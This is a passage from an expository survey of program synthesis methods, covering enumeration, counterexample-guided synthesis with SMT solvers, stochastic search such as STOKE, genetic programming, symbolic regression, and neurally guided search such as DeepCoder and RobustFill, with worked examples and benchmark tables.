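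FlashFill must still choose one of the remaining programs. If improving a part always improves the whole program, it can pick the best option for each part and combine them without listing every program. Its designers first wrote the scoring rules by hand, and later learning them from sample tasks improved the results considerably.

Many operations have no convenient inverse. Gulwani and colleagues give the example of filtering, which keeps the elements of a list that pass some test. Infinitely many combinations of a list and a test give the same result. PROSE, the general framework that succeeded FlashFill, first looks for programs that produce a list containing all the desired elements in order. For each list, it then looks for a test that accepts the desired elements and rejects the rest. The designer of the language must write a rule like this for each operation, which is a lot of work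 but only has to be done once per language. These rules let the synthesiser find programs much too long to reach by enumeration.

A similar structure, the e-graph, stores programs that are equivalent on every input rather than only on the examples. Ritchie and colleagues describe how design software uses it to help turn a long program for a 3D shape into a shorter one that is easier to edit.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

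When the specification is a logical formula that must hold for all inputs, there may be no examples to start with. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Solar-Lezama introduced in his dissertation, creates them during the search. One component proposes a program that is correct on the current examples, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the formula. Any such input becomes a new example, and the search continues. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the program is correct.

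The task of returning the larger of two numbers shows how this works. Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa, in *Scaling Enumerative Program Synthesis via Divide and Conquer*, trace a run of a simple enumerator:

| Proposed program | Input where it fails | Its output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 2 | 3 | 2 |

After a few more rounds, the search produces "if x ≤ y then y else x", and the verifier finds no input where it fails. Running candidates on a handful of inputs is enough to reject most of them before they reach the verifier. Each counterexample rules out the program that failed on it and usually many others, so the loop must end if the program space is finite.

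Solar-Lezama developed the method for Sketch, a language in which a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes for the details. In a simple example from Gulwani and colleagues, the programmer writes ??*x and requires it to equal x+x+x for every x. Sketch fills the hole, ??, with 3.

The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula about numbers, strings of bits or other data true, and returns such values if they exist. To check a proposed program, the solver looks for an input that makes the formula "the program violates the specification on this input" true.

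An SMT solver can also generate candidate programs. Gulwani and colleagues describe a small language for 8-bit numbers in which every program applies one operation to two arguments. A variable with values from 0 to 3 selects addition, multiplication, shifting left or shifting right. Two true-or-false variables determine whether each argument is the input or a constant, and two more variables hold the constants. If the specification requires that the output never be negative, the solver can return a program that shifts the input right by one bit. The shift always puts a zero in the leftmost bit, and a number is negative only if that bit is one.

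The solver can find a constant by reasoning about the formula instead of trying every value. Solar-Lezama compares this to solving 4n = 28 by division rather than by testing n = 1, 2, 3. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that enumerators like theirs handle large constants poorly. The solver's formula, however, grows with the program, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Different ways of writing the same program also slow many solvers, because the solver may have to rule out each one separately.

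Sometimes there is no formula, only a person who can say what the output should be for a given input. The synthesiser can then look for a distinguishing input, one on which two programs that fit the examples disagree, and the person can give the correct output for it. For x+x+x and x*x+2, the number 3 is such an input. Gulwani and colleagues report that for short programs that manipulate bits, this method left only one possible behaviour after at most 25 steps, even when the distinguishing inputs were chosen at random. FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files, similarly shows users a place in the file where two programs disagree and lets them choose the right result.

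### Splitting a task into cases

The program "if x ≤ y then y else x" has six symbols in its tree, but the results x and y have only one each and the condition has three. EUSolver, a synthesiser by Alur and colleagues, takes advantage of this by enumerating results and conditions separately. It collects results until at least one is correct for each example. Then it collects conditions until it can arrange them into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that leads each example to a correct result. At each step it chooses the test that most narrows down which result is right. To find a program for the larger of two numbers, EUSolver needed four results and eleven conditions, whereas the simple enumerator went through hundreds of expressions.

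Dropping duplicates can discard a needed expression here too, because the verifier keeps adding examples. In one run, EUSolver had only the examples x = 1, y = 0 and x = -1, y = 0. The expressions y and 0 were correct on the same examples, so it kept only 0. The next counterexample was x = 1, y = 2, where y is correct and 0 is not. EUSolver therefore keeps a list of the expressions it sets aside and tries them when the one it kept fails, which is faster than starting again.

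Alur and colleagues tested EUSolver on tasks from the 2016 competition for syntax-guided synthesis, with a limit of one hour per task. They compared it with ESolver, a plain enumerator, and CVC4, an SMT solver that derives programs from the specification:

| Type of task | Tasks | EUSolver | CVC4 | ESolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 309 | 206 | 195 | 139 |
| Linear arithmetic | 73 | 72 | 73 | 34 |
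| Input-output examples | 852 | 787 | 39 | 1 |

ESolver failed on nearly all the tasks with examples because their solutions were too long for it to find. A synthesiser that can add conditions may treat an awkward example as a special case, producing a program that may be wrong on new inputs.

Shorter programs reduce this risk, and on the general tasks EUSolver usually found short ones. ESolver always returns the shortest solution, and EUSolver's was equally short on 108 of the 112 tasks that both solved. In other cases, EUSolver's first solution was needlessly long. For one specification, that solution tested separately whether x was 0, 1 or 2, with a different limit for y each time, because EUSolver had not yet generated the condition x+y ≤ 2. When EUSolver kept running after its first solution, it found shorter programs for 18 of 50 difficult tasks, including one that was 55% shorter.

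### How far enumeration reaches

Recent enumerators often try programs in order of estimated probability rather than length. To keep the order right, they maintain a queue of what to build next, and as the queue grows, finding the next program takes longer. Matricon and colleagues designed Eco Search so that this time stays below a fixed limit however long the search runs. They compared it with two earlier methods on FlashFill-style text tasks and on list tasks whose solutions consist of one to five operations. Each method had 300 seconds per task on one processor core, and the results are averages over five runs:

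| Method | Text tasks solved (of 205) | List tasks solved (of 792) |
|---|---|---|
| Eco Search | 129.6 | 633.4 |
| Bee Search | 106.8 | 435.4 |
| Heap Search | 76.4 | 563.8 |

The fixed time limit, however, contributed little, since Eco Search still solved 124.6 and 626.0 tasks without the special queues that guarantee it. Most of the improvement over Bee Search came from keeping separate queues for the different types of expression, which avoids combinations that produce no program. For simple languages, Eco Search took about 9 to 13 seconds to generate a million programs, so it could generate around 25 to 35 million in 300 seconds, not counting the time to run them.

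The length of the programs such a search can find depends heavily on the language. Ameen and Lelis, who developed Bee Search, consider a language with one operation, which joins two strings, and the constants 1 to 1000. To produce 100010001000, a program has to join three copies of 1000. This takes only five symbols, but there are two billion programs of that size. In their tests on 205 text tasks, with a two-hour limit for each, the best version of Bee Search solved 184 when the language contained only the constants given with the task, and 132 when they added the constants from all the other tasks and the letters of the alphabet.

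A synthesizer can also enumerate programs in advance. Gulwani and colleagues describe Unagi, which won a 2013 programming contest to find hidden programs that manipulate 64-bit numbers. Its developers had generated all programs of up to 15 symbols in the contest's language and recorded their outputs on 256 inputs, so Unagi could look up short programs during the contest. For programs of more than 50 symbols, it split the examples into groups, solved each group separately and joined the solutions with conditions. The whole effort took 3,000 hours of computing time.

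Faster hardware has made it possible to search to a similar length on demand. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow, 2026) presents SIMBA, a program that searches for short formulas combining arithmetic with operations on individual bits. One use is understanding deliberately obscured code, in which x+y might be written as (x XOR y) + 2*(x AND y). SIMBA runs on graphics processors, which can test thousands of formulas at once. In 60 seconds per task, it solved nearly all tasks whose shortest known solution had up to 11 symbols, some with 12 to 16, and none with more. In total it solved 1,249 of 2,340 tasks. The SMT-based solver cvc5 solved 581 of these.

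SIMBA numbers all the formulas, reconstructs each one from its number and tests it without storing it or discarding duplicates. Bathie and colleagues also tested a version that stores one formula for each behaviour, as in ordinary bottom-up enumeration. With five input variables, this left only 7.4% of the 439 million formulas of up to ten symbols, but these took up 2.1 gigabytes, and at 11 symbols the processor ran out of memory. SIMBA uses almost no memory, but the number of formulas still grows about tenfold with each additional symbol, so a processor a thousand times faster would extend the search by only about three symbols.

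## Random search and evolution

An enumerator treats a near miss like any other failure. Stochastic search instead makes repeated random changes to a program, favoring those that lower an error score, which measures how far the program is from meeting the specification. It can find programs much too long for enumeration, as long as the score tends to fall on the way to a solution.

### Accepting some bad edits

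A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck at programs such as x+x+x, which fits 1→3 and 2→6 but not 3→11. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this by sometimes accepting an edit that makes the program worse. It makes a random edit, computes the new cost, and accepts the edit with probability

min(1, exp(-β · increase in cost))

The algorithm always accepts an edit that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. The constant β determines how often it accepts edits that raise the cost. With β = 1, it accepts an edit that raises the cost by 3 about 5% of the time, and one that raises it by 6 about 0.25% of the time. With β = 0 it accepts every edit, so the search is purely random, and with a very large β it almost never accepts a worse program.

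If a program's score is the number of examples it gets wrong, one way to get from x+x+x to x*x+2 is to first change a + to *, which gives x*x+x and raises the score from 1 to 2. With β = 1, the algorithm has a 37% chance of accepting that edit each time it proposes it.

Gulwani and colleagues describe a solver that works this way, with β = 0.5, on the task of returning the larger of two numbers. Its current program is "if x ≤ 0 then y else x", which is wrong on two of six examples. Replacing the condition with y ≤ 0 would make it wrong on three, and the solver would accept that edit 61% of the time. The correct condition, x ≤ y, comes up about once in 288 proposals, because the solver has to pick the right node out of six and then the right condition out of 48. There are only 768 programs of this size, so an enumerator would work just as well here.

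If the edits can turn any program into any other, and each edit is as likely as its reverse, the algorithm eventually visits programs in proportion to exp(-β·cost), though this may take impractically long. When the cost is a length in bits and β is ln 2, or about 0.69, exp(-β·cost) equals 2^(-length), the same weight as in Solomonoff's prior.

The cost function can include goals besides correctness. When the aim is faster code, the cost is usually a weighted sum of an error term and a running-time term, as in *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016). A fast program with a few errors may then have a lower cost than a slow correct one, and may be a useful step towards a program that is both fast and correct.

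### STOKE

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used Metropolis-Hastings to search machine code. Their system, STOKE, takes compiled code and looks for a faster sequence of instructions with the same effect. Each candidate has 50 slots, each of which is empty or holds one instruction. Half of STOKE's edits change an operand, which is a constant or a register (a small storage location in the processor). The rest are split about equally between changing an instruction's operation, swapping two instructions, and replacing a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot.

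To measure correctness, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from those of the original code. It adds penalties for faults such as reading from forbidden memory. A theorem prover could check all inputs at once, but it completed fewer than 100 checks per second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs per second, and its yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a wrong candidate is to being correct. STOKE therefore uses the prover only for candidates that pass every test. If the prover finds an input on which the candidate is wrong, that input becomes a new test, as in counterexample-guided synthesis.

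Two refinements made the search much faster. The first was to give only a small penalty to a correct value in the wrong register, which had originally counted as completely wrong. On one routine, the original version did barely better than random guessing in the time the improved version took to find a solution. The second refinement was to draw the random number for the acceptance test before running the tests. With STOKE's β of 0.1, a draw of 0.5 means that a candidate's total penalty may exceed the current program's by at most 6.9, so STOKE can stop testing the candidate as soon as it passes that limit. This almost tripled the number of candidates STOKE could examine per second.

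An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimised code into the equivalent of a good compiler's output, but it rarely matched expert code. Experts often use a different algorithm, and no series of small improvements leads from one algorithm to the other. The search would have to build the new code alongside the old, with the program scoring worse and worse, before deleting the old code. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and scores programs only on correctness, so it can find different algorithms. The optimisation phase starts from correct code, either the original or a result of the first phase, and scores programs on both correctness and speed. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core processors.

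The best-known result is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. From 116 lines of unoptimised code, STOKE produced 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's fully optimised output, and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. The gcc code did four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE found a single processor instruction that does the whole multiplication. In another case it reduced 41 lines to five. On most of the other test routines it matched the compilers. The prover checks the final code for all inputs, so the random search doesn't make these results less reliable.

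STOKE's synthesis phase failed on three of 25 small bit-manipulation routines. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct output contains a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test, and its low error score doesn't help the search find a way to compute the right answer. Schkufza and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any long computation that ends in a single yes or no. STOKE also couldn't change loops. On a routine that doubles every number in a list, it could improve only the code inside the loop, and the result was slower than gcc's.

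### What random search gives up

Schkufza and colleagues compare STOKE with earlier systems that enumerated machine code. One of these reached 12 instructions, but only by restricting the search to 10 to 15 kinds of operation, whereas STOKE's search covered a large share of nearly 400. Even 100 kinds of operation give 10^22 possible sequences of 11, without counting the choice of operands. At a million sequences per second, an enumerator would need over 300 million years to try them all.

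If an enumerator tries every program up to some length without finding a solution, that proves no program of that length or shorter fits. A failed random search provides no such proof, and random search has no natural stopping point. Even when it succeeds, it may miss a shorter solution that an enumerator would have found first.

### Plateaus and restarts

Someone running a random search has to decide when to stop. Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021), in *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis*, ran such searches many times on the same tasks and found that the cost usually stays near one value for long periods, which they call plateaus, with sudden drops between them.

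One of their examples is a program that shifts the bits of x one place to the left and combines the result with x using the "or" operation. The search spends most of its time on programs that return x, such as "x or x" and "x and x". These all have the same score, so nothing guides the search from one to the next. Such groups can be very large. In the toy language, x can be written one way with one leaf, two ways with two leaves (x*1 and 1*x), six ways with three, and 48,620 ways with ten.

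On a single plateau, the chance of escaping at each step is roughly constant, so a search that has been there for an hour is no closer to leaving than one that has just arrived. With several plateaus, some runs quickly find a good route while others wander for a long time, so the average time can be much longer than the typical time. Suppose half of all runs finish within a minute and the other half take 1,000 minutes. The average is about 500 minutes, but restarting any run that hasn't finished after one minute reduces it to about two minutes.

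Restarting can also slow a search, since it discards the run's progress. Koenig and colleagues found that standard restart rules, which don't take the cost into account, slowed the search on tasks where the times didn't vary in this way. Their adaptive method runs several searches and gives more time to those with a low cost. They tested it on 600 competition problems and 1,000 pieces of code from the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Depending on the tasks and the cost function, it was between 1.7 and more than 10 times as fast as a search without restarts, and up to 5.5 times as fast as a standard restart rule. It solved 97% of the tasks at least once in 50 attempts.

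Sometimes a better cost function helps more than a better search. Van Wieringen's bachelor's thesis, *Comparative analysis of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2021), compared several search methods on small tasks, including programming a robot to carry a ball to a goal. The first cost function added the ball's distance from the goal to the robot's distance from its final position. Some searches sent the robot straight to its final position without the ball. After van Wieringen changed the cost function to count the steps remaining at each stage, Metropolis-Hastings and four other methods solved all 250 tasks.

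In a drawing task, the cost function counted the wrong pixels. Moving the cursor doesn't change any pixels, so Metropolis-Hastings moved it at random. A best-first search that began by joining instructions into short sequences did much better, because one of its steps could both move the cursor and draw. Van Wieringen points out that designing a perfect cost function would amount to solving the problem by hand.

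### Genetic programming

Genetic programming works with a population of programs, initially random, rather than changing one program at a time as Metropolis-Hastings does. It scores each program's fitness, for example by counting the examples it gets right, and favors fitter programs when selecting parents for the next generation. As Gulwani and colleagues describe, it can then copy a parent unchanged, mutate it by replacing a randomly chosen branch of its syntax tree with a new random one, or cross two parents by swapping a branch of one with a branch of the other. In some recent systems, a language model writes the mutations.

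Crossover can bring together parts that different programs have found separately. Suppose the examples are again 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11, and the population includes these three programs:

| Program | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 2 | Error at x = 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x+2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| x*x+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x*x+x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Crossing x*x+x with x+2 can produce x*x+2. Two of the 15 possible swaps do this, one by swapping the last x with the 2 and the other by swapping the branch x*x with the single x. But a selection rule based on total error is unlikely to choose x+2. One common rule draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total, and x+2 has a higher total than either of the others.

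Lexicase selection compares programs on one example at a time. It puts the examples in random order and keeps only the programs with the smallest error on the first. It then keeps the best of these on the second, and so on until one program is left or the examples run out. In the table, x+2 is selected whenever x = 1 comes first, which is a third of the time, and x*x+x is selected otherwise. The program x*x+1, which is no better than x*x+x on any example, is never selected. If the rule picks two parents independently, the chance of getting x+2 and x*x+x is 4/9, so about 6% of crossovers produce the solution. In general, lexicase selection helps when different programs have solved different parts of a task, because adding up the errors hides what each one does well.

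How well genetic programming works depends heavily on the fitness measure, and Gulwani and colleagues note that designing a good one takes insight and creativity. They report that researchers have used genetic programming to repair faulty programs and to find new algorithms for mutual exclusion, which stop two processes from using the same resource at once. In van Wieringen's robot test, it solved only 19 of the 250 tasks, even with the improved cost function. This is weak evidence about the method in general, because it comes from one student implementation.

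### Bloat

Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, a problem called bloat. In the toy language with subtraction, x*x+2 could grow into x*x+2+(x-x)*E, where E is any expression. Since x-x is zero, E has no effect. If E has 21 symbols, the whole program has 31, so about two thirds of random changes to a single symbol fall inside E and leave the outputs unchanged. Most changes to the short version would break it. The padded program therefore has more offspring that still work, and padding can spread through the population even though it doesn't improve any program's outputs. Even without this advantage, random changes tend to make programs longer because there are many more long programs than short ones, as with the 48,620 ways to write x with ten leaves.

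Bloat makes programs slower to run and harder to read. The simplest remedy is a size limit, such as the 16 nodes that Koenig and colleagues allowed. They also required every instruction to be connected to the result, which rules out unused instructions but not the expression E above. Another remedy is to include length in the cost function. Short code may still be hard to follow. In a talk about programs like STOKE, Schkufza (2018) described their results as "often inscrutable".

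### Fitting formulas to data

Symbolic regression applies the same methods to mathematical formulas. Random edits and crossover change the structure of a formula, and ordinary numerical fitting can adjust its constants. Measurements contain noise, so the formula with the smallest error isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose the measured values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 3.1, 5.8 and 11.2. The first three formulas below have the smallest squared error for their length in the toy language, and the fourth also uses subtraction and decimal constants:

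| Formula | Symbols | Squared error | Value at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 86.09 | 10 |
| x*x | 3 | 12.49 | 100 |
| x*x+2 | 5 | 0.09 | 102 |
| 1.35*x*(x-1)+3.1 | 9 | 0 | 124.6 |

The last formula fits the measurements perfectly. But if the true law is x²+2 and the measurements are off by up to 0.2, the formula has fitted the noise, and its prediction at x = 10 is more than 20% too high. Symbolic regression programs such as PySR therefore return a list like this, with the best formula found at each level of complexity. The user can look for the point after which longer formulas fit only slightly better, which here is x*x+2.

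Description length reduces this trade-off to a single number, the bits needed to write the program plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose each symbol takes three bits and each correction takes eight, and the examples are again the exact ones, 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11. The program x is three bits long but gets all three outputs wrong, for a total of 27 bits. The program x+x+x takes 15 bits and needs one correction, for a total of 23. The program x*x+2 also takes 15 bits but needs no corrections, so its total is 15. Useless code always raises the total, so this score also discourages bloat.

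### AlexNot

In December 2026, Case and Danger applied this idea to the ARC puzzles. Their solver, AlexNot, uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress a puzzle's grids as much as possible, scoring each program on its errors and complexity. Instead of relying on blind mutation, it guides the search with hand-written pattern-matchers based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. AlexNot also returns a range of programs with approximate probabilities instead of only the best one, which is useful in a contest that allows two tries.

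AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 of its 120 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. ARC Prize lists the top three scores of the 2025 contest as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot's score would have placed it third at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, though the comparison is only approximate because the contest used private puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while building a solver. The result is still notable because ARC-AGI-2 leaves out the puzzles that contestants solved in 2020, mostly by brute-force search.

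On the contest's hardware, AlexNot went through all 240 private and semi-private puzzles in under five minutes. Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC, the neural network that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is about 7.5 percentage points more than NVARC scored alone, so if the puzzle sets are comparable, AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that NVARC couldn't. Another version, AlexNot-ODE, applies the search to symbolic regression. It recovered known differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business, using sparse and noisy measurements over time.

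By the end of 2026, solvers built on language models had scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 but used far more computation. The agents Frieder describes used a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter model and ran for up to twelve hours on four GPUs.

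## Neural networks that guide the search

Enumeration and random search start every task from scratch, even after solving a thousand similar ones. Neurally guided search instead uses a neural network trained on earlier tasks. Given the new task's examples, the network estimates which programs, or parts of programs, are likely, and the search tries those first.

### The arithmetic of guidance

Suppose a solution takes ten choices, each among five options. There are 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible sequences, and random guessing takes that many tries on average. If a guide gives the right option a probability of 0.8 at every step, the probability of guessing the whole sequence correctly is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the search takes about nine guesses on average. A much less certain guide still helps, since the average is 1,024 guesses with a probability of 0.5 at each step and about 169,000 with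 0.3.

Giving the right option a very low probability at just one step can undo most of the gain. If the guide is as good as before at nine steps but gives the right option a probability of only 0.0001 at the tenth, the average number of guesses rises from nine to about 75,000. If it gives the right option a probability of zero, the search never succeeds.

One precaution is to ignore the guide 5% of the time at each step and pick one of the five options uniformly at random. The right option then has a probability of 0.77 at steps where the guide is good and at least 0.01 where it is bad. With a good guide, the average number of guesses rises from nine to 14, but if the guide rules out the right option at one step, the average rises only to about 1,050.

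### Probabilistic grammars

A probabilistic grammar turns the network's estimates into an order for the search. It gives each rule of the language a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. The toy language has five rules, one for each symbol. If each has a probability of 0.2, the five-symbol program x*x+2 has a probability of 0.2^5 = 0.00032.

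Now suppose a network predicts from the examples that the program involves squares and the number 2. The best probabilities it could assign for x*x+2 are 0.4 for x, 0.2 each for 2, + and *, and 0 for 1, in proportion to how often the program uses them. The program's probability rises to 0.00128, only four times as high as before. The gain is limited because this kind of grammar uses the same probabilities at every position in the tree. More detailed grammars let the probabilities depend on the neighbouring operations.

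A search that tries programs from most to least probable reaches a program of probability p within 1/p tries, because otherwise more than 1/p programs would each have probability at least p, and the total would exceed 1. For x*x+2, this guarantees success within 3,125 tries with equal probabilities and 781 with the better probabilities. The search actually needs at most 237 tries with equal probabilities, which is the number of programs with up to three leaves, and at most 42 with the better ones.

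### Heap Search and SQRT Sampling

Fijalkow and colleagues developed Heap Search to try programs in this order without first listing them all. The network runs once per task to set the probabilities, and the search then keeps a queue of candidates sorted by probability. When it takes x+x from the queue, for example, it adds 2+x and x+2, replacing one x with the next most likely expression, 2. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that Heap Search produces every program exactly once and in the right order.

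But Heap Search can't discard duplicates, as Ameen and Lelis point out. In a language with only 1, 2 and addition, 1+1 duplicates 2, but the search reaches 1+2 and 2+1 only through 1+1, so dropping 1+1 would lose them too.

Fijalkow and colleagues also studied a search that draws programs at random and needs no memory of those it has tried, so it may draw the same one repeatedly. This search takes fewer tries on average if it draws likely programs somewhat less often than the guide's estimate of their chance of being right, and unlikely programs somewhat more often. Suppose program A is right with probability 0.9 and program B with probability 0.1. Drawing them at those rates takes 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 tries on average. Drawing A 75% of the time and B 25% takes 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6.

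The general rule follows from the same sum. Let D(x) be the probability that x is the right program and Q(x) the probability of drawing it. Drawing x takes 1/Q(x) tries on average, so the overall average is

Σ D(x)/Q(x)

Moving a small probability ε from program y to program x lowers the term for x by about ε·D(x)/Q(x)² and raises the term for y by about ε·D(y)/Q(y)². When Q is the best possible, no such move reduces the average number of tries, so D/Q² is the same for every program. Q(x) is therefore proportional to the square root of D(x), which is why the method is called SQRT Sampling. The average number of tries is then (Σ √D(x))².

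Taking square roots makes the guide less confident. In the ten-choice example, suppose the guide's probabilities are accurate, so that its favourite option is right 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. The square roots, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.5 for the favourite and 0.125 for each of the others:

| Steps where the favourite is right | Average tries, guide's own probabilities | Average tries, square roots |
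|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9 | 1,024 |
| Eight | 2,384 | 16,384 |
| None | 10 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Average over all cases | 9,765,625 | 112,590 |

Sampling with the guide's own probabilities is faster than blind guessing on most tasks, but no faster on average, because the rare tasks on which the guide is badly wrong take so long. If there are infinitely many programs, the average is infinite. For programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, SQRT Sampling needs 5.83 tries on average, compared with two for enumeration in the best order. But if the five rules of the toy language are equally likely, the square roots of the programs' probabilities add up to infinity, and every method of sampling with repeats, including SQRT Sampling, has an infinite average.

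Fijalkow and colleagues tested these methods on 137 list-processing tasks, using probabilities from a trained network and allowing 100 seconds or a million programs per task. Heap Search solved 97 tasks. A*, an older method, tries the same programs in the same order but generated them only about a sixth as fast, so it solved 85. SQRT Sampling did slightly worse than A*.

### DeepCoder

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train such a guide without a collection of human-written programs. Its programming language works on whole numbers and lists of them, and has 34 building blocks, including sorting, reversing, adding up a list, and small operations such as "multiply by 4" or "is negative". One program keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result. For one input, it outputs -12, -20, -32, -36, -68. The output alone gives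 clues to the program, since the numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order.

The method has three steps:

1. Enumerate programs in the language, discard those with useless steps or a shorter equivalent, and run the rest on suitable inputs. This produces a large set of tasks with known solutions.
2. Train a network to predict, from five input-output examples, which of the 34 building blocks the program contains. The network gives a separate probability for each one.
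3. For a new task, run the network once and use its probabilities to order the search.

In one version, a depth-first search tries the functions in order of probability at each step. In another, called "sort and add", the search starts with only the most likely functions and tries every program it can build from them. If none fits, it adds the next most likely function and starts again.

Sort and add can make a search much shorter or several times longer, as a simplified calculation shows. If each of five steps can use any of 34 functions, there are 34^5, or about 45 million, possible sequences. Sort and add starts with the function the network ranks highest, then adds the next one and searches again until it finds a program. If all the needed functions are among the top eight, it tries at most 1^5 + 2^5 + ... + 8^5 = 61,776 sequences. But if the network ranks a needed function last, the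 repeated searches can total about 281 million sequences, about six times as many as a single search with all the functions.

Balog and colleagues first tested DeepCoder on 500 programs of three steps. They measured how much time per task each search needed to solve 60% of them, with the network's predictions and with only the overall frequency of each function. They also tried the predictions with λ², an existing synthesiser for list programs:

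| Search | Without network | With network | Speed-up for 60% of tasks | Speed-up for the easiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 314 ms | 110 ms | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| Sort and add | 861 ms | 27 ms | 31.5 | 62.2 |
| λ² | 84.2 s | 13.5 s | 6.2 | 80.4 |

These tasks were easy, since there are only about two million programs of three steps and the depth-first search could try about three million per second. A harder test used five-step programs, of which there are around 10^10. The network had seen only shorter programs in training, but it still made all three searches significantly faster.

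The test tasks came from the same language as the training tasks. Balog and colleagues acknowledge that five examples with numbers up to 256 probably give more information than typical users would. They also found that DeepCoder's language could express only the simplest problems from programming competitions.

### Networks that write whole programs

In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a network to write the program itself, one symbol at a time, in a language similar to FlashFill's. They trained it for a day on two graphics processors, using 256 million random programs with four examples each. They then tested it on 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets. For each task, the network was given four examples, and its program had to produce the right output for six more entries. It succeeded on 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural synthesiser.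 FlashFill also scored 92%, but its designers had developed it on these same tasks.

RobustFill still depended on search. When the network picked the most likely symbol at each step, its program fit the examples about half the time. Devlin and colleagues raised this to 92% with a beam search, which extended the 1,000 most likely partial programs side by side. The search ran the partial programs as it built them and dropped any whose output didn't match the beginning of the desired text.

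Devlin and colleagues also trained a similar network to write the missing spreadsheet entries directly, without a program. It got all six entries right on 53% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a program-writing network of the same design that could try 100 candidate programs. Unlike a directly written answer, a program can be tested on the four known examples before anyone relies on it.

When the examples contained typing errors, RobustFill solved 80% of the tasks and FlashFill 6%. FlashFill looks for programs that reproduce the examples exactly, so one wrong letter can rule out the program the user wants. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a 2025 paper, notes that purely neural synthesisers are generally more robust to such errors but don't guarantee correct programs. It also describes search methods that tolerate errors without a neural network, by finding the program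 with the fewest mismatches instead of requiring a perfect fit.

### Guides that look at partial results

RobustFill's network chose each symbol from the examples and the symbols already written. In execution-guided synthesis, the network also uses the results of running the finished parts of the program. *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* (Nye, Pu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 2+1 and 6/2, which look different as text but both equal 3. In the toy language, the finished part of x*x+□ gives 1, 4 and 9. The desired outputs are 3, 6 and 11, so the network only has to detect that each is 2 higher.

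Many partial programs can't run, though. Nye and colleagues describe a program that builds a tower by repeating two steps four times: stack a column one block high, then move □ places to the right, where □ is a number not yet chosen. The loop can't run until that number is filled in. But if the target picture has columns two blocks high, no number will make the program correct.

People can sometimes write rules to detect such dead ends, as in top-down enumeration, but they have to work out useful rules for each language. Nye and colleagues instead ran the finished parts of a program and trained networks to approximate the effect of the unfinished parts. Their method solved at least 5% more tasks than other neural methods in each of three areas: towers, lists and text.

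Their method needs a separate network component for every operation in the language. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) points out that this makes the method hard to use beyond small languages. It instead trains one network to estimate the program's state after each step.

In *ExeDec* (2023), one network predicts what the next step should produce, and another writes code to produce it. For the toy task, the first might predict 1, 4 and 9, and the second would write x*x. Turning 1, 4 and 9 into 3, 6 and 11 then takes only one addition. The search pursues several attempts in parallel, so one wrong prediction doesn't necessarily end it.

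### Guided bottom-up search

Bottom-up enumeration avoids the problem of holes because every expression it builds can run. *BUSTLE* (Odena, Shi and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate from an expression's outputs how likely the expression is to be part of the solution. The network receives the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the output is the beginning of the desired text or has the same length as that text. Each answer is "yes for all examples", "no for all" or "mixed".

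BUSTLE delays low-scoring expressions rather than discarding them, by treating each as up to five symbols longer than it is. The five-symbol cap limits both the harm from a confident but wrong prediction and the benefit from a good one. Ameen and Lelis removed the cap in one version of Bee Search, which solved more text tasks than versions with earlier scoring rules.

Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova (2020), in *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, described Probe, which has no neural network and needs no training tasks. Probe starts with equal probabilities for all the rules in its grammar. Whenever it finds programs that solve some of the examples, it raises the probabilities of the rules those programs use and restarts the search.

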